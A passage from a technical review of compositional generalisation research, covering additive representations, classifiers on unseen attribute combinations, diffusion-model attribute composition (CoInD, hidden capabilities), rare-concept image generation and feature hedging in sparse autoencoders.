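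The arrangement of the seen cells also affects accuracy when the code is only roughly additive. Suppose the average code of each seen combination has an independent error with the same variance. With one full row and one full column of a ten-by-ten grid, every missing code is a sum or difference of three averages, so its error has three times the variance of a single average. In a loop of 20 cells, the most distant missing codes can be estimated from nine averages along one side of the loop or 11 along the other. Even the best estimate, which combines both, has about five times the variance of a single average.

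### Adding pictures and adding energies

The two-partner result starts from an additive code. Other theories start from how the factors produce an image.

An additive decoder draws a separate picture from each part of the code and adds the pictures together. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) considers codes that have one part, called a slot, for each object. If changing one object never affects how another looks, and the training data cover the possible values of each slot, an additive decoder also draws unseen combinations of objects correctly. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) shows that additive decoders include all sufficiently smooth decoders in which each pixel depends on only one object, as well as some others. But an additive decoder can't generally combine the shape and position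 of the same object.

Mahajan and colleagues therefore add energies instead of pictures. An energy is a number that is low if an image fits a description and high if it does not. With one energy for colour and one for shape, the probability of an image x is

p(x | colour, shape) = exp(−E₁(x, colour) − E₂(x, shape)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and depends on the combination but not on the image. One energy can detect red things and the other can detect squares, even if a red square's colour and shape determine the same pixels. The rule for the missing cell now applies to log-probabilities:

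log p(x | red square) = log p(x | red circle) + log p(x | blue square) − log p(x | blue circle) + a constant

In their example, four groups of points have Gaussian distributions centred on (+1, +1), (−1, +1), (+1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the last group is missing from training. Combining the log-probabilities of the first three in this way gives a Gaussian centred exactly on (−1, −1).

An ordinary classifier that predicts combinations learns to give an unseen one a probability of zero. Compositional risk minimization (CRM) corrects for this in two steps. It first trains a classifier that scores each combination by summing one energy per factor, plus an adjustment for each seen combination. It then treats all combinations, including the missing one, as equally likely and calculates new adjustments from the training images.

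Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM by fine-tuning pretrained networks on five data sets, each with one group removed, such as water birds photographed on land. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group, averaged over the choice of missing group.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CRM | CRM with no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird and background) | 43.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
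| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 39.0% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (images) | 60.5% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The new adjustments made a large difference to CRM's accuracy, which was only 55.7% on Waterbirds and 58.9% on CelebA with the old ones. On NICO++, an image data set with 360 groups, some of them missing from the original training set, CRM reached only 40.3%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training.

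The theorem behind CRM assumes that the trained classifier gives the right probabilities for every possible image, including images that look like the missing combination. If red squares are missing, for example, the model must have learned how improbable a picture of a red square is given the label "red circle". A finite training set contains practically no such pictures, so the theorem does not rule out the encoder errors that Montero and colleagues found. Pretraining may help, because a pretrained network has probably processed similar images.

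### What networks learn from scratch

Uselis and colleagues also tested whether networks learn an additive code on their own. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to name two factors of an image, with a separate linear classifier for each. They used the test images to choose the best point in training, so the results are optimistic.

When each factor had three values and each value was paired with two values of the other factor, the network was nearly perfect on the six seen combinations. On the other three, its accuracy for handwritten digits in different colours fell by about 78 percentage points. In each data set, accuracy on one factor fell much less, by between 3% and 17%. Because the six seen combinations formed a loop, a classifier could have inferred the other three if the code had been additive.

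A loss of 78 points leaves an accuracy of about 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This may be because each colour appears with two of the three digits in training and only with the third in the test images. A network that uses colour to rule out a digit therefore rules out the correct one.

More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues used at least four times as much training data, up to 30,000 images for two data sets and 120,000 for two others, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower. But this experiment used only one partner for each value, so more images could not have helped, as in the original grid. A smaller repeat on MPI3D is more informative because it used two partners for each value, and more images did not help there either.

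Wider coverage helped much more. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 60,000 images each time, using ten digits and ten colours. Its average accuracy for digit and colour on unseen combinations rose from 66.0% when the images covered 40% of the combinations to 95.1% when they covered 80%. A vision transformer, a different type of network, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%.

The codes went through three phases as coverage increased. To find out what information the codes contained, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on all the combinations, including those the network had not been trained on. They measured additivity with R², the share of the variation in the codes explained by a sum of one vector per factor value.

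| Combinations in training | Can a probe trained on all combinations read the factors? | Structure of the code | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | poorly (under 80%) | mixed | about chance |
| 10% to 75% | almost perfectly from about 25% | partly additive | 60% to 80% from about 25% |
| above 75% | almost perfectly | R² above 0.8, factors nearly perpendicular | above 90% on most data sets |

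In the middle phase, the code contains the information, but a classifier trained on the seen combinations can't always extract it from new ones. Suppose that the red circle is at (−1, −1), the red square at (−1, +1) and the blue square at (+1, +1). An additive code would place the blue circle at (+1, −1), but this code places it at (−0.2, −2). A classifier trained on the first three objects would separate red from blue at zero on the first dimension, so it would misclassify the blue circle as red. If it had also been trained on the blue circle, it could have used the first dimension minus 0.2 times the second, which is negative for both red objects and positive for both blue ones.

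The theorem shows that 20% of the combinations on a ten-by-ten grid are enough to read an additive code, but the networks formed clearly additive codes only when they trained on more than 75%. The theorem assumes the encoder is given, so it does not show how many combinations the encoder needs to learn such a code.

The percentages are not fixed thresholds. The network failed on the digits even with six of the nine combinations in training, which is 67% of the grid. Adding more values to each factor generally improved accuracy on unseen combinations, even when each value kept the same number of partners and the share of combinations in training therefore fell. Memorising pairs may help a network less when it has to tell ten colours apart on ten digits.

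Uselis and colleagues conclude that wider coverage forces networks to learn an additive structure, which then allows them to generalise. Their results fit this explanation, but coverage could also improve accuracy more directly, because when only one combination per value is missing, the training set contains many close neighbours of each unseen combination. Varying the additivity of the representation while keeping coverage fixed would separate the two effects.

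### Does generalisation require an additive code?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* assumes that linear classifiers generalise to unseen combinations and derives the structure that the representations must then have. The main theorem applies to a fixed encoder and factors with two values each, such as red or blue. Gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss trains one linear classifier per factor.

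The training set can contain either any selection of just over half the combinations, or one combination and all those that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, there are 1,024 combinations, of which the first option uses 513 and the second uses 11. For the grid, both options mean any three of the four cells.

The theorem makes two main demands. Whichever valid training set the classifiers use, they must be correct on every combination. They must also give the same probabilities for every possible input, whichever of these sets they were trained on. The second demand is called stability. Together, these demands imply that the code is additive and that the factors change it in perpendicular directions. For the grid, the proof works as follows:

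1. When a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the line with the widest margin. Scale the colour score so that it is −1 at the edge of the margin on the red side and +1 on the blue side.
2. If the blue circle is missing, the blue square is the only blue picture, so it must lie on the edge with a score of +1. If the blue square is missing, the same is true of the blue circle. By stability, the line is the same in both cases, so both blue pictures have a colour score of +1. The same argument gives −1 for both red pictures, and the shape scores are likewise −1 for circles and +1 for squares.
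3. The shortest path between the two classes runs at right angles to the line. There is one such path to the blue square when the blue circle is missing, and one to the blue circle when the blue square is missing. Both start somewhere between the two red pictures, and both have the same length and direction.
4. The shape score must therefore change by the same amount along both paths. It cannot fall on the way to the blue square, which has the highest shape score, or rise on the way to the blue circle, which has the lowest. It must stay constant, so one path joins the two squares and the other joins the two circles. Changing red to blue thus moves the code by the same vector for both shapes, which makes it additive.
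5. This vector leaves the shape score unchanged, so it is perpendicular to the direction in which the shape score increases. By the same reasoning as in steps 3 and 4, that is the direction in which the code moves when a circle becomes a square.

The paper also proves the converse. If a code for two-valued factors is additive and the factors act in perpendicular directions, classifiers trained this way on any valid training set are correct on all combinations.

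An additive code can fail if its directions are not perpendicular. Suppose that changing red to blue moves the code by (2, 0), and changing a circle to a square moves it by (1.5, 1). If the red circle is at (0, 0), the red square is at (1.5, 1), the blue square is at (3.5, 1) and the missing blue circle is at (2, 0). The boundary with the widest margin between the red pictures and the blue square is at 2.5 on the first dimension, so the classifier labels the blue circle red. The correct rule is the first dimension minus 1.5 times the second, which gives 0 for both red objects and 2 for both blue ones. One could find this rule by solving for the vector of each value, as in the two-partner construction, but ordinary training does not find it.

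Neither condition requires a separate dimension for each factor. Rotating the grid's disentangled code by 45° makes each dimension depend on both colour and shape, but the code stays additive and the two factors still act in perpendicular directions. A linear classifier would generalise equally well from the rotated code. According to this theorem, generalisation with linear classifiers depends on the code's geometry, not on disentanglement in the sense of one factor per dimension.

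The paper also proves that linear classifiers for k factors need a code with at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. For example, three lines divide a two-dimensional code into at most seven regions, but three two-valued factors have eight combinations.

### How much depends on stability

The paper calls stability "an idealization" that will likely hold only approximately in practice. Without stability, classifiers can be accurate even if the code is not additive. For example, if the red circle is at (−1, −1), the red square at (−1, +1) and the blue square at (+1, +1), moving the blue circle from (+1, −1) to (+1.2, −1) makes the code non-additive. Widest-margin classifiers trained on any three of the pictures still classify the colour and shape of the fourth correctly, but their boundaries move slightly from one training set to another.

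An appendix gives more extreme examples. For two factors with any number of values, codes can be arranged in a plane so that linear classifiers identify every combination, although no sum of vectors reproduces the arrangement. Some regions in these examples can be arbitrarily thin, so a small change to an image could change the answer. The paper presents stability as a way to exclude such solutions. This is reasonable, but it means the theorem is about robust generalisation, not accuracy alone.

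Requiring the same encoder for every training set is a further idealisation. A network usually learns its encoder from a single data set, and removing a combination could change the encoder as well as the classifiers. The paper lists this among its limitations. It also leaves open how additive a code must be if stability holds only approximately, which is the relevant case for real networks.

### Pretrained vision models

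Even large image collections lack many combinations. LAION-400M contains 400 million captioned images from the web, but when Uselis and colleagues tabulated which adjectives and nouns occurred together, most combinations were absent. Rare or missing ones included "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

A sparse table can still be connected. The 2026 paper used ImageNet-AO, a collection of images each captioned with an adjective and a noun. The collection had 3,243 images for the 80 most common adjectives and 80 most common nouns, so at least 49% of the 6,400 possible pairs were missing. The equations for the adjective and noun vectors still had the highest possible rank, 159, which means the images connected all the words. If the code had been exactly additive, the available pairs would have determined all the missing ones.

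The two papers by Uselis and colleagues examined whether pretrained models have such codes. They covered several families of models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. For these models, "unseen" means that a combination was missing from the classifier's training data. It may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

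In the 2025 paper, the researchers recovered a vector for each factor value from two combinations per value, then used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations. No model was perfect, but on every data set the best one was more than 90% accurate for at least one factor. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 did best on shapes, sizes and orientations.

Pretraining also did not remove the need to train on many combinations. On a set of abstract shapes, a small network using features from the largest DINO model was 70% accurate on unseen combinations after training on 25% of all combinations, and 95% accurate after training on 93%. With CLIP's features, the figures were 64% and 84%.

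*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* measured how closely pretrained codes match the predicted geometry. It kept only the directions that linear classifiers used and rescaled them so that no single direction dominated. The R² for additivity was then 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

These scores are hard to interpret on their own. In one of the paper's illustrations, a two-dimensional code contained no information about one of the two factors, but its R² was 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 afterwards. The comparison with the random baseline is therefore more informative, and it suggests that pretrained codes are partly additive.

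The directions for different factors were also nearly perpendicular. The average cosine between them, ignoring its sign, was about 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Between directions within the same factor, it was about 0.54. In a randomly initialised network, the cosine between different factors was 0.32. On ImageNet-AO, the gap between the within-factor and cross-factor averages was much smaller. For one CLIP model, the average was 0.10 among nouns, 0.14 among adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

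Researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations in dSprites, MPI3D and a set of rendered animals, then tested them on held-out combinations. Models with more additive codes were more accurate on the new combinations, and this relationship persisted when the researchers varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%. However, the models also differed in architecture, training data and objective, any of which could affect both additivity and accuracy.

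The 2026 results give little support to the idea that scale alone makes codes additive. The paper reports similar R² scores across models ranging from about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In separate experiments on synthetic data, networks trained from scratch developed more additive and more nearly perpendicular codes when they had to predict more factors. This fits the earlier finding that the variety of combinations and values matters more than the number of images. The paper suggests that larger models may eventually converge on the geometry it describes, but none of the pretrained models it tested had done so.

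## Confounded attributes in image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to images, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. This prediction determines the score, ∇ log p(x), the direction in which a small change makes the noisy image x more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps while the noise level falls. A conditional model also receives the requested attributes, such as the digit 4 and the colour cyan. Training sometimes omits one or both attributes, so the same network learns a score for the pair, for each attribute alone and for images in general.

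### Combining attributes by adding scores

There are two ways to request a cyan 4. The user can give the model both attributes at once, or combine the scores for the separate attributes:

∇ log p(x | 4, cyan) = ∇ log p(x | 4) + ∇ log p(x | cyan) − ∇ log p(x)

The second way gives more control, because the user can put more weight on one attribute or subtract an attribute's score to exclude it. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if digit and colour are independent given the image, so that p(4, cyan | x) = p(4 | x) p(cyan | x). This condition differs from that of Funke and colleagues, who require codes to be independent given one of the factors.

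Two theoretical papers examine when such combinations work. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that adding scores gives the intended result if the distributions factorise in a particular way. In its experiments on combining up to nine objects, composition failed in a setting that was far from meeting this condition. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) builds on the idea that diffusion models produce new images by fitting together local patches. It proves that distributions with a certain compositional structure have scores that are local in this sense.

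### How confounding enters the scores

A model that learns from confounded data also learns confounded distributions for the separate attributes. For the digit 4, the training data give

p(x | 4) = Σ p(x | 4, colour) p(colour | 4),

where the sum runs over the colours. If half of the 4s in training are green or pink, the same should be true of the images that the model generates when asked for a 4 in no particular colour. Gaudi and colleagues argue that this is why combining attributes fails. The score for "4" already carries a preference for certain colours, which interferes with the score for "cyan".

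For clean images, the wrong proportions would do no harm as long as every pair occurs. A clean picture of a cyan 4 shows both its digit and its colour clearly, so the two are independent given the image, however often they occur together. But a diffusion model works with noisy images for most of the process. When an image has a faint cyan tint and an unreadable digit, a model trained on confounded data can predict the digit from the colour. The attributes are then dependent given the image, and the formula no longer holds. The noisy measurements of foot length and height had the same effect, since the best estimate of each factor used information about the other.

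Missing pairs cause a more serious problem. Suppose the grid has no blue squares, and the other pictures form compact groups around (−1, −1) for red circles, (−1, +1) for red squares and (+1, −1) for blue circles. Because all the blue pictures are circles and all the squares are red, the score for "blue" points towards (+1, −1) and the score for "square" towards (−1, +1). Combining the two scores produces images near (0, 0), halfway between red squares and blue circles, although blue squares belong at (+1, +1).

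### Ten digits in ten colours

Gaudi and colleagues trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in ten colours, with uniform, non-uniform or partial support. With non-uniform support, half of the images of each digit had one of two colours, and the rest were divided among the other eight. With partial support, each digit appeared in only two colours, except for 9, which appeared in one. These 19 pairs form a connected chain, which would be just enough to determine the other 81 if the structure were additive.

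A separate classifier checked whether each generated image had the requested digit and colour. The partial-support results in the table are for unseen pairs only.

| Support | Pair requested directly | Separate attributes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Non-uniform | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Partial | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Non-uniform support did not affect direct requests, because the training data included every pair, but it did affect the combined scores, as expected if the attributes are dependent given a noisy image. With partial support, direct requests for unseen pairs succeeded a third of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among the hundred pairs.

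The researchers also measured how far each model departed from independence given the image, and found values of 0.16 for uniform support, 0.30 for non-uniform support and 2.75 for partial support. Gaudi and colleagues name the Jensen–Shannon divergence as their measure, but in its standard form it cannot exceed 1 bit, so only the order of these values is informative.

Confounding may not be the only reason for the errors. After training with non-uniform support, the standard model generated 4s whose colours had an entropy of 1.71 bits, compared with 3 bits for the 4s in the training data and 3.32 bits for ten equally common colours. The generated colours were therefore less varied than those in the training data.

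### A penalty for dependent attributes

The remedy that Gaudi and colleagues propose, called CoInD, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

‖s(x, digit, colour) − s(x, digit) − s(x, colour) + s(x)‖²

Here, s is the network's score for a noisy training image x, given the listed attributes. The penalty is zero if the score for the pair equals the combination of separate scores in the formula above. For images with more than two attributes, training uses two chosen at random each time.

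In the example without blue squares, the penalty links the separate scores to those for the three pairs in the data. If it is zero for all three, combining "blue" and "square" gives

s(blue square) = s(blue circle) + s(red square) − s(red circle).

Mahajan and colleagues use the same rule for log-probabilities. If the groups have the same spread, the rule leads to (+1, +1), where blue squares belong. It relies on the three scores being correct at that point, although the network has seen few or no images nearby.

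The penalty's weight can be too small or too large. A small weight changes little because the usual objective pulls the separate scores back towards the confounded data. With very large weights, the model effectively ignored the attributes, since giving the same score for every request also makes the penalty zero.

The next table gives the share of images with the requested attributes when the methods combined separate scores. The middle column shows LACE, which trains a separate model for each attribute.

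| Data set and support | Standard model | One model per attribute | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, uniform | 98.15% | 96.40% | 99.99% |
| Digits, non-uniform | 86.10% | 82.61% | 99.95% |
| Digits, partial | 7.40% | 10.85% | 52.38% |
| Shapes3D, uniform | 83.75% | 91.19% | 95.31% |
| Shapes3D, partial | 51.56% | 62.07% | 91.10% |

CoInD almost eliminated the errors on digits when the training set included every pair, but it still failed on nearly half of the requests when some pairs were missing. It generated some unseen pairs correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never. In some failures, the digit's colour came partly from a neighbouring pair in the training set.

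The penalty also helped when the researchers requested the pair directly. On digits with partial support, direct requests for unseen pairs succeeded 68.82% of the time with CoInD, up from 33.14%. On Shapes3D, the standard model already reached 95.88% on direct requests. Gaudi and colleagues used the training split of Schott and colleagues, who had likewise found that nearly all models trained on it predicted the factors of new combinations well. The standard model's low score of 51.56% for combined requests on Shapes3D was therefore a failure to combine the attributes, since it could draw almost all of the combinations when they were requested directly.

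### Smiling men and blonde women

The results on photographs are mixed. Gaudi and colleagues removed all smiling men from CelebA and trained the models on the other three combinations of sex and smiling. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real photographs of smiling men, and lower values are better.

| Method | Requested directly | FID | Attributes combined | FID |
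|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.51% | 61.21 | 10.55% | 95.41 |
| One model per attribute | not possible | not possible | 24.20% | 80.40 |
| CoInD | 8.63% | 43.97 | 8.79% | 43.76 |

When the methods combined attributes, CoInD produced the requested attributes less often than either of the other methods, although its images were more realistic. This may be partly because a smile occupies only a small area of the image. Some of CoInD's faces had only a weak smile, and increasing the smile's weight helped the classifier detect it, with little effect on FID. In the standard model, increasing the weight also added long hair and make-up, which suggests that its score for "smiling" included features of the smiling women in the training data.

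CoInD did much better on hair colour. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, removed blonde women from CelebA instead. The standard model then produced the requested attributes in 41.33% of its images, and CoInD did so in 85.43%. When trained on all four combinations, the standard model reached 96.58%.

They then used 20,000 generated images, spread evenly over the four combinations, to train a classifier for blond hair. On real photographs, its accuracy for the worst group was 80.7% when trained on images from CoInD and 55.8% when trained on images from the standard model. Ordinary training on the real photographs gave 4.0%, and the energy-based method of Mahajan and colleagues gave 73.3%. However, overall accuracy was lower with CoInD's images (84.1%) than with the standard model's images (90.0%) or the energy-based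 method (93.0%).

In a third experiment, Gaudi and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model pretrained on many captioned images, and fine-tuned it on CelebA without smiling men. The prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity" gave the right attributes 56.57% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.57% with CoInD. Combining separate prompts for "smiling" and "male" worked 14.19% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.15% with CoInD. One model's success rate can therefore depend heavily on how the attributes are requested. The experiment does not test an unseen combination, because Stable Diffusion had very probably seen smiling men during pretraining.

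### Combinations that appear late in training

Earlier experiments with small synthetic images tracked how compositional abilities develop. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) begins with the observation that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in unusual colours but, when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, changed the background or the lighting instead.

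In a controlled experiment, researchers trained diffusion models on images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The models received the three properties as separate labels, so failures could not come from misreading a text prompt.

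The models learned the training combinations first. Combinations that differed from the nearest training example in one property followed at around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The small blue triangle, which differs in two, appeared at around epoch 40. Three of the four training combinations were red, so the models were slow to learn to change the colour to blue.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden appearance of the small blue triangle with a simple formula. If a model needs n skills and learns each with probability p at every step, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

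(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05, the probability that the model has a given skill is 64% after 20 steps and 87% after 40. The probability that it has all three skills rises from 26% to 66%. The ability to draw the combination therefore improves more abruptly than the individual skills. How sudden the improvement looks also depends on the measure. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the accuracies for shape, colour and size, and progress looked much smoother when they used an additive measure.

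More training helped with only some data sets. In one, the training set contained small blue triangles, large red circles, large red triangles and large blue circles, so the only small objects were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. In an additive code, these four combinations would determine the other four, but no other combination in the training set differs from the small blue triangle in just one property. Fine-tuning with large blue triangles, which differ from it only in size, did not correct the error. Fine-tuning with small circles caused the model to forget combinations it had already learned.

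In a test on CelebA using sex, smiling and hair colour, combinations again tended to appear in order of their distance from the training set. One combination did not follow this order, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the larger number of women in the data.

### Abilities that prompts do not reach

A model may be able to draw a combination before it does so on request. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue ones. Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the training combinations. If size differed more noticeably than colour in the pixels, the model got the size right first and drew a small red circle. If colour differed more noticeably, it drew a large blue one.

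At intervals during training, the researchers requested small blue circles in three ways:

- In the ordinary way, with the same kind of input as in training.
- By adding or subtracting the components for particular properties, such as "blue", inside the network.
- By exaggerating the input, for example by asking for a stronger blue than any in the training set.

The second and third methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary requests reached almost 100% accuracy at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

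Park and colleagues investigated what the model still lacked at 6,000 steps, using a run in which ordinary requests eventually worked. They took the part of the network that processes the input, as it was at the end of training, and copied it into earlier versions of the model. Ordinary requests then succeeded from about the same point in training as the other two methods did. The rest of the network could already draw small blue circles, and later training mainly taught the model to connect the request to that ability.

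The difference was larger on photographs. A model trained on CelebA without any women in hats never produced them from ordinary requests in two million training steps. Changing the values inside the network did produce them, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps.

Captions can cause the same problem. Park and colleagues describe a text-to-image model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Captions seldom mention that a strawberry is red, so the model may learn that "strawberry" also means red. In a synthetic version, the training set contained red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and the researchers removed the word "red" from some of the triangle captions. With complete captions, the model drew a blue triangle correctly, although it had never seen one. As the researchers removed the word from more captions, the triangle turned purple and then red. The training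 images were the same throughout, so the captions alone determined whether the model could separate colour from shape.

When half of these captions were incomplete, ordinary requests for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. Exaggerated requests reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

These experiments show that a failed prompt is weaker evidence of entangled representations than it might seem. The model may represent colour and size separately but still fail to translate the request into the right values. Such a failure would resemble the encoder errors that Montero and colleagues found.

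However, a successful intervention does not prove that the failure always lies in the request. The experimenter has to know which direction inside the network represents "blue", and supplies information that the prompt did not convey. The combinations were also fairly easy, since colour and size are both ordered factors. A better request would not have helped the decoder that failed even with the true factor values.

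### Current image generators

Recent models usually succeed on rare pairs of concepts, but they still do worse than on common pairs. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 113 pairs of concepts that seldom occur together and on a common counterpart for each pair. A vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1 for whether it showed both concepts in the right relationship.

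| Model | Common pairs | Rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Z-image | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| BAGEL | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Show-o2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

All ten models scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs. Some of these pairs may well have been in the training data, so the scores are weak evidence about combinations that never occurred there. The rare pairs also involve different concepts from the common ones, and these concepts may be harder to draw for reasons other than rarity. The comparison between the two versions of BAGEL is cleaner because both had to draw the same rare pairs. The version that reasons before drawing scored 0.07 higher, which suggests that some of the failures came from how the model interpreted the request.

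Lei and colleagues did not test closed models on these pairs, but they did test them on prompts that change a law of nature and describe the visible result. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93 on ordinary prompts and 0.76 on the altered ones. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and FLUX.2-dev from 0.83 to 0.48. The closed models lost less than the best open ones, but these prompts require more than combining two attributes.

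In another test, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects or attributes in the altered prompts with descriptions, to avoid words strongly tied to a usual appearance. This raised the scores of all ten open models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. They infer that diffusion models link attributes mainly through words, whereas models that process text and images in one network link them at a deeper level. The scores give this little support, since two of the four diffusion models gained only 0.02, while Show-o2, a single-network model, gained 0.06.

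*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which requests for "a shrimp made of steel" or "a yawning orange" produce images closer to the ordinary object. *RADIANCE* (2026) attributes such errors to how often the usual version appears in the training data. A model asked for a dolphin with thorns may produce a normal dolphin even if it can draw dolphins and thorns separately.

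If the ability is present, changing how the model generates an image should help without further training. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) tested this on video generators, which tended to leave out the snow when asked for a snowy beach and to show a rainbow by day when asked for one at night. A language model first rewrites the prompt, replacing the rare element with its most common counterpart, so that "a snowy beach" becomes "a tropical beach". At each step, the generator makes a prediction for both prompts, and the method removes the part of the guidance that leads towards the common version. The videos then matched the original prompts better. Videos generated from the common prompt alone also looked much like the original failures, which supports the view that the models had drifted towards the common combination.

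Clocks are an extreme case of a confounded attribute, because watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image models on pictures of three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The other prompts asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Among the 20 current models, all three clocks were right in 34% of the images when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the positions of the hands in words. Adding a drawing of a clock dial as a reference raised this to 75%. The models could therefore draw the requested times much more often than they did from text alone, although the drawing also gave them visual information that the words did not.

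## Correlated features in language models

Correlated properties cause similar problems in language models. These problems arise when researchers try to split a model's internal activations into separate features, and when they fine-tune a model on data in which a task always comes with an unwanted trait.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model computes a long vector of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Many researchers assume this vector is roughly a sum of feature directions. The vector for "Canada", for example, might combine directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Models seem to represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly and a single dimension is hard to interpret.

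A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a code in which only a few latent dimensions, or latents, are active at once. Its decoder multiplies each active latent by its direction, then sums the results and a constant bias vector. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents small. Ideally, each latent represents one feature.

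Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with fewer latents than there are features can lower its error by blending correlated features in one latent. They call this feature hedging.

### One latent for two features

In their simplest example, an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each of length 1 when active. Feature f₁ is active 25% of the time. Ideally the latent would represent f₁ alone, and the bias would add the average amount of f₂.

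With one latent, all the reconstructions lie on a line. Without a sparsity penalty, the squared error is lowest when this line follows the first principal component of the activations, which depends on the covariance of the two features:

Cov(f₁, f₂) = P(f₁) × [1 − P(f₁)] × [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)]

If the covariance is zero, the principal component is the feature with the larger variance. Otherwise it contains some of both. Suppose that f₁ is "dog" and f₂ is "golden retriever", which is active 20% of the time when "dog" is active and never without it. The variances are 0.1875 and 0.0475, and the covariance is 0.0375. The principal component lies at an angle θ from f₁, where

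tan 2θ = 2 × 0.0375 / (0.1875 − 0.0475) = 0.54.

This gives θ = 14°, so the best latent contains 0.25 units of "golden retriever" for each unit of "dog". The table shows the same calculation for four cases.

| Relation | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | f₂ per unit of f₁ in the best latent | Error with f₁ alone | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
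| f₂ only occurs with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.37 | 0.144 | 0.137 |

In the last case, the bias adds some f₂ to every reconstruction, and the latent subtracts part of it when f₁ is active because f₂ is then less likely. Such negative components may be common, since most topics rarely occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative component of "Harry Potter".

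Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on these four cases and found the same pattern. With independent features, the latent represented f₁ alone and the bias contained 0.2 units of f₂. When f₂ occurred only with f₁, the latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁. When the features were positively or negatively correlated, the latent mixed f₁ with a component of f₂ that had the same sign as the correlation.

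A stronger sparsity penalty helped only in the positively correlated case, where a blended latent also becomes active when f₂ occurs alone. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 prevented the blend, but 0.001 did not. If f₂ never occurs alone, or if the blend is negative, this does not make the latent active more often, so the penalty does not discourage blending.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated features perfectly. Feature hedging therefore differs from the mixing in VAEs, which comes from a fixed, independent prior and can occur even when the model has a dimension for each factor. An SAE has no such prior and blends features because it has too few latents, and because a rough reconstruction of both features has a lower squared error than an exact reconstruction of only one.

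### Hedging in real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. Any original latents that had contained parts of the new latents' features should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the original latents moved in the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement in random directions.

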